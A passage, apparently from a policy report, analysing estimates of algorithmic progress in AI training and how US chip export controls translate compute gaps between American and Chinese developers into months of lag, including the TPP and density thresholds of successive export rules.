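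Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since become more doubtful about such figures. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho points out that the 2024 model assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. Published estimates of progress in pretraining range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

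Newer estimates that include post-training are mostly higher:

| Source | What it covers | Fall in required compute per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023, reconstructed from experiments | 2.1 times | 11 months |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training, early 2026 | 10 times (80% interval 2 to 50) | 3.6 months |
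| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | All training, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 3 months |

The last row comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each of several capability levels. The median trend is a 16-fold fall per year, and an average using the author's own weights is 60-fold. In the discussion under it, the author accepts that the data leave out many proprietary models, because nobody outside the companies has good estimates of their compute.

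Catch-up progress is most relevant to a developer behind the frontier because it concerns results someone else has already achieved. But it includes gains that depend on the leader, such as those from distillation, so it may overstate what a developer could do alone.

Using more limited comparisons, Epoch AI calculates a lower rate, with training becoming 2 to 5 times more efficient each year. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

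### The price of running a model

Roodman and Bye (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of running a finished model to reach a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. This figure is easy to mistake for a measure of training efficiency. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

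Cheaper chips, smaller models and competition between sellers can all lower that price without making training any cheaper. A developer can even lower it by spending more on training, for example by training a small model on far more data. The price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reach the score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. Using the 13-fold figure to calculate training compute would therefore treat a fall in selling prices as an improvement in training methods.

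### Gains that grow with scale

Estimates such as Ho and colleagues' treat a better method as equally useful to everyone. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by trying to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' work implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a 21.7-fold gain, so the improvements partly overlapped.

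Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers (which split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts models raised the total to about 76-fold, which left a gap of roughly 290-fold.

Most of that gap could disappear if some methods help more as compute grows. Suppose the old method has exponent b₁ in the scaling law and the new one has a larger exponent b₂, with the same floor. To match a model trained with C FLOP under the new method, the old method needs an amount proportional to C^(b₂/b₁). The gain is that amount divided by C:

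gain ∝ C^(b₂/b₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If b₂ is a quarter larger than b₁, the gain grows tenfold each time compute grows 10,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The Transformer's advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss became harder. They then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023:

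| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times |
| Better division of compute between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The middle change followed a correction to the scaling laws. A 2020 study had recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. In 2022, a DeepMind study known as Chinchilla found that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. The two approaches work about equally well for small models, so the correction helps only large ones.

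On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the gain. At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, the total gain over the whole period might be only 20-fold, which is less than the improvement in hardware over ten years.

The extrapolation is very long. Ho notes that the experiments all used less than 10^18 FLOP, and those on LSTMs less than 10^17. The LSTM's exponent is also uncertain, because researchers have spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the total as 6,930-fold, about twice the figure in the paper's later text. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows is much stronger than the evidence for how large it becomes.

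Measured progress also depends on the baseline model. If developers keep training the same kind of mixture-of-experts model with more compute each year, their methods appear to improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM. Their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold, so that comparison shows no progress. A fast historical rate can therefore come from one old discovery combined with growing budgets, and it may not continue for a developer whose budget stops growing.

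Better data may also explain the fast estimates. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. Progress of 10 times a year would mean a million-fold gain in efficiency, yet the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain it. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better data, including text written by other models. Gains from data don't necessarily depend on scale in the same way, though producing synthetic data also takes compute.

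If gains grow with scale, a developer short of chips has less compute and also gets a smaller efficiency gain from its methods. The second disadvantage may be modest for a company that is already large. With the exponents in the example above, a developer with a tenth of the compute gets a gain 1.8 times smaller. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used about 250 times the 2023 compute budget in the table, so its developer was already working at a scale where Transformers do well. The very large differences that Gundlach and colleagues report are between frontier models and tiny ones.

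Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, similarly argues that a large rise in compute over a decade can greatly inflate the apparent gain from an old discovery, but that the effect is small over a single year because compute grows only a few-fold. In an invented example, a company that triples its compute measures a threefold gain, when it would have measured a 2.5-fold gain with compute held constant.

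### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published data suggesting that pretraining had recently begun to improve much faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki 2026), reports the loss of the company's base models, meaning models after pretraining but before post-training, on OpenAI code kept out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews (Yang 2026). OpenAI says models began solving long-standing open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76. At these three losses, the typical probability given to the correct token is 37%, 40% and 47%.

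METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then calculated how quickly the loss had fallen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. With steady growth in compute, a scaling law instead predicts a slowdown, with each year's fall in loss smaller than the last.

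This does not mean that methods improved seven times as fast. If G is the yearly growth in effective compute, the scaling law gives

yearly fall in loss ≈ b × (L − E) × ln G

If nothing else on the right side of the equation changed, ln G rose 7.1-fold. A company whose effective compute had been growing 1.5-fold a year would then have sped up to 18-fold a year, and one whose effective compute had been doubling each year would have sped up to nearly 140-fold. Outsiders do not know the earlier growth rate for OpenAI's base models or the floor E.

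OpenAI's chart also plots loss against date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP instead. Without that plot, no one outside OpenAI can tell how much of the change in loss came from better methods and how much from larger runs.

The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, it then released a model around March 2026 that combined two years of accumulated research, and used chips it already had to train larger models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise finds little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz notes that the measurements may be affected by OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and by the small size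 of the test text.

The two explanations have different consequences for export controls. If larger runs caused most of the drop, chips still determine how good a base model can be. If better methods caused it, the compute needed to reach a given loss fell sharply in 2026, and other developers could benefit once they learned those methods. The published data are consistent with either explanation or a mixture of the two.

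Broader measures of ability do not show the same break, according to Techkoll, a Swedish news site. It reports that METR offered a possible explanation in a December 2026 note: models differ in how much they gain from writing a longer answer, and loss does not measure that.

### Post-training and inference

Anthropic published a loss curve in December 2026 that also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with about equal pretraining loss, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

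From pretraining compute alone, an analyst would have predicted little difference between those two models. Total training compute is a better predictor, but only if the analyst knows how the developer divided it. The roughly tenfold saving in pretraining compute from reasoning models also came with much higher inference costs, Gundlach and colleagues note, because such models write many more tokens before they answer.

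A model's test score therefore now also depends on how much inference compute the tester allows. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, but cannot separate the effects of more reinforcement learning and more inference, which arrived together. One measure, based on the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning did not focus on such restricted conditions.

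Some of the faster progress may have been a one-time gain. The forum discussion *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that reinforcement learning compute was quickly catching up with pretraining compute and had almost matched it in Grok 4. If the acceleration ends once the two are equal, progress will be less than a year ahead of the longer trend.

The shift both helps and hurts a country denied chips. A developer without enough chips for a larger pretraining run could still gain a lot from post-training while that took little compute. But if the best results need long answers or many attempts, each use of the model takes more compute, and the country cannot make up for its chip shortage with one well-planned training run.

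### Whether finding better methods takes compute

Most development compute goes to experiments, judging by OpenAI's 2024 spending. It is less clear whether a small developer could find the same methods with fewer experiments.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the most valuable methods are hard to find without many chips. Josephson's team reviewed the history of several model families and tested improvements on a 165-million-parameter model. Three changes that work at any size together gave a 3.5-fold gain. The team credits methods that depend on scale, chiefly the Transformer and its descendants, with gains of 10-fold to 50-fold or more. One of their examples is multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major problem, so its value became clear only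 later.

The mistaken scaling advice of 2020 also supports Josephson's argument. Later researchers traced the error partly to the original experiments' use of small models. Developers could not have seen how much compute that advice wasted until they trained much larger models.

The Transformer is a weaker example than it first appears. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, a modern version needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute in runs of around 10^15 FLOP. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed does that much arithmetic in under three seconds. The advantage also grew visibly as their small models got larger, so a researcher with a few chips could have seen that the Transformer was worth scaling up, though predicting how far the advantage would continue would have taken much more compute.

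Josephson reports Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few developers can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers can get.

DeepSeek provides evidence for both sides. It trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million on faster chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek needed fewer partly because it developed a more compact form of attention and used a mixture of experts, so a shortage of chips did not prevent important research. But Josephson classes the most useful of these methods as ones that work best at scale, and DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 chips, so its success is little evidence of what a developer with only fifty could do.

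Josephson expects export controls to slow the discovery of major new methods but not to stop progress, since improvements that work at any scale will continue. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, but the evidence comes mostly from pretraining. Much of the recent progress took place in post-training, and Ho finds too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend.

AI systems that do research could make chips more important. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027. Each automated researcher needs inference compute to run and more compute to test its ideas, so a company with more chips could run more of them. But automated researchers might also get more from each experiment, which would help a developer with few chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case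 in which better algorithms stop helping once there is too little training compute to use them, so even a very large number of automated researchers could not make up for missing chips.

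## Converting a compute gap into a delay

A compute gap is a ratio, but someone judging export controls usually wants to know how many months they gain. Suppose the leader's training compute grows g times a year and a follower always has 1/R as much. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own compute has grown R-fold. In years, that takes

lag = ln R / ln g

Calculating the delay from doubling times gives the same answer. A tenfold compute gap is 3.3 doublings, so the follower is 33 months behind if compute doubles every ten months and 17 months behind if it doubles every 5.2 months.

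A tenfold compute gap between companies is realistic. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put American labs' advantage at 10 to 100 times, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. The lag is proportional to the logarithm of the gap, so a hundredfold gap lasts only twice as long as a tenfold one.

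### When the gap stays constant

Better methods shorten the wait. Let a be the factor by which they multiply effective compute each year. If both developers have the same methods, then

lag = ln R / (ln g + ln a)

With a = 3, close to Ho and colleagues' historical estimate for pretraining, fivefold growth in compute becomes 15-fold growth in effective compute. A tenfold gap then gives these lags:

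| Growth in compute per year | Lag from compute alone | Lag with shared algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | 33 months | 14 months |
| 5 times | 17 months | 10 months |

The shortest of these delays is a little longer than the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones since 2023, which is seven months according to Epoch AI.

Shared methods leave the gap unchanged. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains that the biggest spender reaches each new capability first and has moved on to more advanced ones by the time others can afford it.

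If export controls hold China at a tenth of American compute, China is always 3.3 doublings behind, so faster growth means a shorter delay. Someone who expects the controls to maintain that gap should therefore find the 5.2-month doubling time less encouraging than the ten-month one, since it roughly halves the delay from compute alone. But at the 5.2-month rate, the gap stays constant only if China's compute also grows fivefold every year.

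The formula should also use the compute gap between the two countries' largest projects, not between the countries as a whole. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts US AI compute at five times China's but forecasts a Chinese lag of only three to six months through 2028. It assumes that China will pool most of its chips in one national project with 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American company will have 15% to 20%. The American company would then have 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, which the formula converts to a delay of two or three months if compute grows 15-fold a year, compared with seven months for a fivefold gap.

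### When the follower's compute is frozen

If a follower starts level with the leader and gets no more compute, as in the example near the start, faster growth widens the gap. After three years, the gap is about 12-fold if the leader's compute doubles every ten months and about 120-fold if it doubles every 5.2 months.

A single formula covers both cases:

lag = ln R / (ln h + ln a)

Here R is the gap when the leader reaches a given level, and h is the factor by which the follower's compute grows each year. The leader's growth rate affects the lag only by changing R, because the follower is then working toward a fixed target. If the gap stays constant, h equals g. If the follower's compute is frozen, h is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the follower can reach the target only through better methods.

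There are two ways to measure how far behind a frozen developer is. With a = 3, they give quite different answers after three years:

| Doubling time at the frontier | Compute gap | Age of the leader's model that the follower can now match | Wait to match the leader's newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 12 times | 16 months | 27 months |
| 5.2 months | 120 times | 21 months | 52 months |

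In the last row, the follower is 21 months behind when we compare today's models, but it needs more than four years to match the leader's newest model. If the gap were constant, the two measures would be equal.

Real developers fall between these cases. Using data up to January 2025, Epoch AI found that the training compute of the largest Chinese language models had grown by a factor of 2.9 a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8 elsewhere. At their own growth rate, Chinese developers would have needed about two years to reach the level the rest of the world had then, which implies an eightfold gap. If both sides also shared algorithmic progress of 3 times a year, the lag would be 12 months. If both compute trends continued, the gap would grow by a factor of 1.7 a year and the lag would reach 20 months after three years.

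It is unclear whether the gap is growing. In April 2026, Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap had hardly changed, which would explain why Chinese models had not fallen further behind. But it saw reason to expect the gap to widen soon, because American companies were building data centres with millions of chips.

In the CSIS paper, Harithas accepts that China can probably already build a 100,000-chip cluster, as large as those used for the biggest American training runs at the time. Fast growth in training compute therefore supports his argument for controls only if China's compute stops keeping pace.

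### Scharre's model of a developer held to older chips

The most detailed published calculation is in Scharre's 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. It imagines a developer that can use no chip better than those of 2020, when Nvidia released the A100, which the United States later barred from sale to China. The developer can buy as many of these older chips as it can pay for. Scharre took the inputs mostly from Epoch AI's research:

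| Input | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | doubles every 7.0 months | 5.7 to 8.6 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | doubles every 2.1 years | 1.6 to 2.9 years |
| Cost of the largest runs | doubles every 9.7 months | 7.3 to 13.5 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | doubles every 8.4 months | 5.3 to 13 months |

The third row follows from the first two. The projection starts from GPT-4 in 2022, at $50 million and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

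A developer held to 2020 chips pays more for the same arithmetic each year, by a factor of

penalty = 2^((year − 2020) / 2.1)

| Year | Penalty | Frontier run on the newest chips | Same run on 2020 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 times | $50 million | $100 million |
| 2024 | 4 times | $280 million | $1 billion |
| 2026 | 7 times | $1.5 billion | over $10 billion |
| 2027 | 10 times | $3.6 billion | about $36 billion |
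| 2028 | 14 times | $9 billion | $120 billion |

The tenfold penalty for 2027 depends only on how quickly chips improve, so it would be the same whether training compute doubled every five months or every ten. Compute growth affects the dollar amounts, and Scharre concludes from the penalty and the dollar amounts together that a restricted developer would soon be unable to keep pace. The dollar projection has held up fairly well so far. It gives $650 million for 2025, and Grok 4 cost around $500 million.

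Scharre nevertheless expects the restricted developer to trail the frontier by only two to three years if new methods remain widely available. The general formula gives the same result. Suppose the developer can spend as much as the leader spent on a 2027 model, and waits until better methods cancel the tenfold penalty. That takes 3.3 doublings of algorithmic efficiency at 8.4 months each, or 28 months.

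But this lag also grows. Each further year of missed chip progress adds four months, because 8.4 months divided by 2.1 years is 4 months per year. The lag is 24 months for a frontier model from 2026, 36 months for one from 2029 and 48 months for one from 2032. The estimate of "two to three years" therefore applies only to the late 2020s.

Two of Scharre's examples understate what the developer would pay after waiting. The cost of matching a 2026 frontier model falls from over $10 billion to around $50 million by 2030, and the cost of matching a 2028 model falls from $120 billion to $600 million by 2032. Scharre attributes both 200-fold drops entirely to algorithmic progress, but doubling efficiency every 8.4 months cuts costs only 52-fold in four years. The inputs yield a 200-fold drop only if the developer also gets better chips, which the model rules out. With better algorithms alone, the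 costs would be roughly $200 million and $2.3 billion. This error does not affect the estimate of two to three years.

That estimate has a wide range because its inputs are uncertain. Across the interval for chip performance, the 2027 penalty ranges from 5 to 21 times. Across the interval for algorithmic efficiency, a tenfold penalty produces a lag of 18 to 43 months. Epoch AI's newer estimate of chip progress, 1.49 times a year since 2023, would raise the 2027 penalty to about 13 times.

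### If the rules leak or change

Scharre presents the penalty as an upper bound and assumes that the controls work perfectly, which they have not done. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, far less than the fivefold penalty in Scharre's model for 2025.

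Scharre also assumes that the most powerful chip a Chinese company may buy stays the same. If the US government permits newer chips, as it has with the H200, the lag shrinks by four months for every year of chip progress it allows. Permitting chips three years newer would cut the 2027 penalty from ten times to less than four times, and the lag from 28 months to 16.

Tighter rules can also slow the follower. After the United States announced its November 2026 rule on remote access, the Chinese company Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects this gap to grow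 to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

The interval between releases and the lag are different quantities, but the formula connects them. If releases came half as often and each still brought the same improvement, progress would slow from 15 times a year to about 4 times a year. Crossing a tenfold gap would then take 20 months instead of 10, and longer if the leader widened the gap in the meantime.

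### If methods do not spread freely

Leading companies now publish less about their methods, and Scharre warns that this could slow the spread of capabilities. If the compute gap is tenfold, compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic progress is threefold a year, learning each method six months late would raise the follower's lag from 10 months to about 13. If the follower's compute is frozen, its lag would rise by the full six months, because new methods are its only source of progress.

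Copying takes time even without secrecy. Epoch AI points out that a developer who understood a rival's innovations on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. In practice, the developer would also have to work out which ideas mattered. Academics took seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

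Gundlach and colleagues found that a developer with less compute may gain less even from the same methods. In the earlier example, this turns a tenfold gap in compute into an 18-fold gap in effective compute. At 15-fold annual growth, that lengthens the lag only from 10 months to 13.

A developer whose compute never grew would lose much more, because part of the threefold yearly gain would come from running methods at ever larger scale. Without that part, its gain would be only about twofold a year. Three years into the freeze, with frontier compute doubling every 5.2 months, it would need more than eight years to match the leader's newest model, compared with a little over four at the full threefold gain.

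A developer who had to find all its own methods would face a further problem. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the level of algorithmic efficiency, E is experimental compute, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how strongly progress responds to compute. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Halving the growth rate of all research compute therefore halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

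Whitfill and colleagues apply this to OpenAI's own spending projections, not to export controls. In their forecast, AI that can complete month-long software tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 because compute growth slows. They tested one of the model's predictions on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found broadly consistent results, which they do not consider decisive. They assume that compute, not the number of researchers, limits progress.

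The same model can be used to estimate how much longer a follower would take to catch up without access to the leader's methods. Suppose fivefold annual compute growth produces threefold annual algorithmic progress. A developer whose compute grew only 2.3 times a year would then improve its methods about 1.8 times a year, and would need 20 months to cross a tenfold gap. With access to the leader's methods, it would need 14 months.

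Distillation shortens the delay because it helps the follower and not the leader. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that it makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but does not close it. Narrowing the gap to 3.3 times would cut the lag from 10 months to 5. A leader could limit this by keeping its best models private or restricting who may use them.

### If money cannot buy enough chips

Scharre calls it naive to assume that a restricted developer can simply buy more old chips, because it is difficult to make them work together. In RAND's example, matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, with more electricity and harder engineering. If a developer could get only as many Huawei chips as its rival had B200s, it would have a third of the rival's compute, which is a delay of only about five months if training compute grows 15-fold a year. Getting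 the chips in bulk is the more serious problem. Epoch AI finds that US controls on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to produce chips on the scale that frontier models need.

Chinese companies also have less to spend, and a calculation that ignores this overstates the effect of export controls. Chan testified to a US House committee that both the controls and limited capital hold Chinese labs back. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

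Separate handicaps multiply the compute gap, so the delays they cause add up. The AI Futures Project cites reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American ones. Together with its 60% price penalty, this produces a 6.4-fold gap, or a lag of eight months at 15-fold annual growth. The higher price accounts for two of those months and the lower spending for six. Export controls may also explain some of the lower spending, though, because Chinese companies cannot spend money on chips that sellers are barred from selling them.

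### Which input matters most

The growth of the follower's own compute matters most, because it determines whether the lag stays constant or keeps increasing. In the base case below, the gap is tenfold, both developers' compute grows fivefold a year and both share algorithmic progress of 3 times a year. Each other row changes only what it lists:

| Case | Lag behind a model released now | Lag behind a model released in three years |
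|---|---|---|
| Base case | 10 months | 10 months |
| Gap of 3 instead of 10 | 5 months | 5 months |
| Gap of 100 instead of 10 | 20 months | 20 months |
| No algorithmic progress | 17 months | 17 months |
| Algorithmic progress of 10 times a year | 7 months | 7 months |
| Both developers' compute grows 2.3 times a year | 14 months | 14 months |
| Follower's compute grows 2.9 times a year | 13 months | 22 months |
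| Follower's compute frozen, leader's grows 2.3 times a year | 25 months | 52 months |
| Follower's compute frozen, leader's grows 5 times a year | 25 months | 78 months |

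## Reading the US export rules

How quickly a Chinese developer's compute grows depends partly on which chips the US government lets it buy, and the government has changed the rules several times. In early 2023 a Chinese company could legally buy a chip that did arithmetic as fast as Nvidia's best. In August 2025 the fastest data-centre chip Nvidia could sell to China was about one-fifteenth as fast as its B200. By the end of January 2026 the fastest chip it could sell there was just under half as fast as the B200.

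The rules set out how BIS will judge licence applications and rarely forbid a sale outright. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS normally refuses the application, which in practice bars the chip. There is no default answer under "case-by-case review".

### What the rules measure

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = speed × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Speed is measured in trillions of operations per second, and a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length makes the formats comparable. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way. If the formats give different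 results, the rules use the highest.

TPP describes a single chip, so a manufacturer could stay under a limit by dividing a fast chip into several slower ones and selling the customer all of them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added a second measure to prevent this:

performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres

A quarter of an H100 would have a quarter of the TPP but the same density. Only silicon made with advanced transistors counts towards the area used to calculate density, so a manufacturer cannot lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon.

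The third measure is memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes a chip can exchange with its memory each second. It isn't part of TPP, but it often limits how fast a chip can generate text more than arithmetic speed does, because the chip has to keep reading the model's parameters from memory.

The October 2023 rule combined the first two measures. For data-centre chips going to China, the tests were:

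| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 25 days' notice to BIS, which could object |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 25 days' notice to BIS, which could object |
| Any other combination | | Neither |

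The H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the limit, and its area of 814 square millimetres gives it a performance density of 19.4.

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within these limits. It uses the same silicon as the H100 with most of the arithmetic speed disabled, and performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, and its density is 2,368 / 814 = 2.9. Because the TPP is just under 2,400, the density only has to be below 3.2. At a TPP of 2,400, the density limit would drop to 1.6. Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 to China without a licence or a notice.

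The density limit makes such chips expensive to produce. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs an area of at least 750 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2. The manufacturer has to use almost as much advanced silicon as for an H100 but gets 15% of the speed.

The H20's memory, however, is faster than the H100's, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350. So although the chip was poor for pretraining, it was good at generating text, which both inference and reinforcement learning require. Comparing TPP alone exaggerates how much the rule held Chinese companies back in those two uses.

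### Chips sold to China

The first rule, in October 2022, required a licence only for chips that both scored at least 4,800 on a forerunner of TPP and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both limits, with 4,992 and 600. Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, which kept the full arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. Slower connections make it harder to use thousands of chips together, though DeepSeek did so to train V3.

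A year later BIS concluded that some chips outside the controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the connection test. This change put the A800 and H800 over the limit, and the H20 became the best chip Nvidia could sell to China.

The government then reversed itself twice on the H20. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20, citing the chip's memory and connection speeds. In July it said it would grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. The published thresholds stayed the same throughout, so neither change appeared in the regulations.

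In January 2026 the limit rose sharply. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names two examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review |
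| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The MI325X is less than 1% below the TPP limit, which suggests that officials set the limit with existing products in mind. The rule covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip to fit just under the limit, as it did with the H800 and H20.

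Exporters also have to meet several conditions:

- The chips must not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity from them.
- An independent laboratory has to test each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must not be a military user and has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.
- Total sales of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received since it went on sale.

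Because of the last condition, this rule limits quantity as well as speed. The allowance depends only on sales of the same product, so it will stop growing once American customers stop buying H200s.

Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, explain that testing in the United States also lets the government collect a 25% tariff on chips that would otherwise go straight from Taiwan to China. They doubt officials can check who uses the chips after arrival, because companies can resell them or buy through intermediaries.

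The best chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China changed as follows:

| Date | Best chip for China | TPP | US chip for comparison | US advantage per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | H800 | 15,824 | H100 | None |
| 2024 | H20 | 2,368 | H100 | 6.7 times |
| August 2025 | H20, with a licence | 2,368 | B200 | 15 times |
| From January 2026 | H200, with a licence | 15,824 | B200 | 2.3 times |

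Scharre's model, in which a developer can never buy anything better than a 2020 chip, fits none of these periods well. In 2023 the restriction was looser than that, by 2025 it was tighter, and in 2026 it was looser again. Even chips that the US allows to be sold may not reach Chinese buyers. Tang and Tran cite reports that the Chinese government approves imports selectively and sometimes makes buyers purchase domestic chips as well.

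### Chips in other countries

A Chinese company can also use chips that never enter China, either by buying them for a foreign subsidiary or by renting them. The October 2023 rule addressed the first route by requiring a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule required licences for the best chips worldwide and for the parameters of advanced closed models. The parameter requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level no model in Epoch AI's data had reached at the time.

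Most of the rule's requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. The announcement left it unclear which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, without the required licences. In guidance issued in May 2026, BIS (2026) said that such sales had needed a licence all along because the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule.

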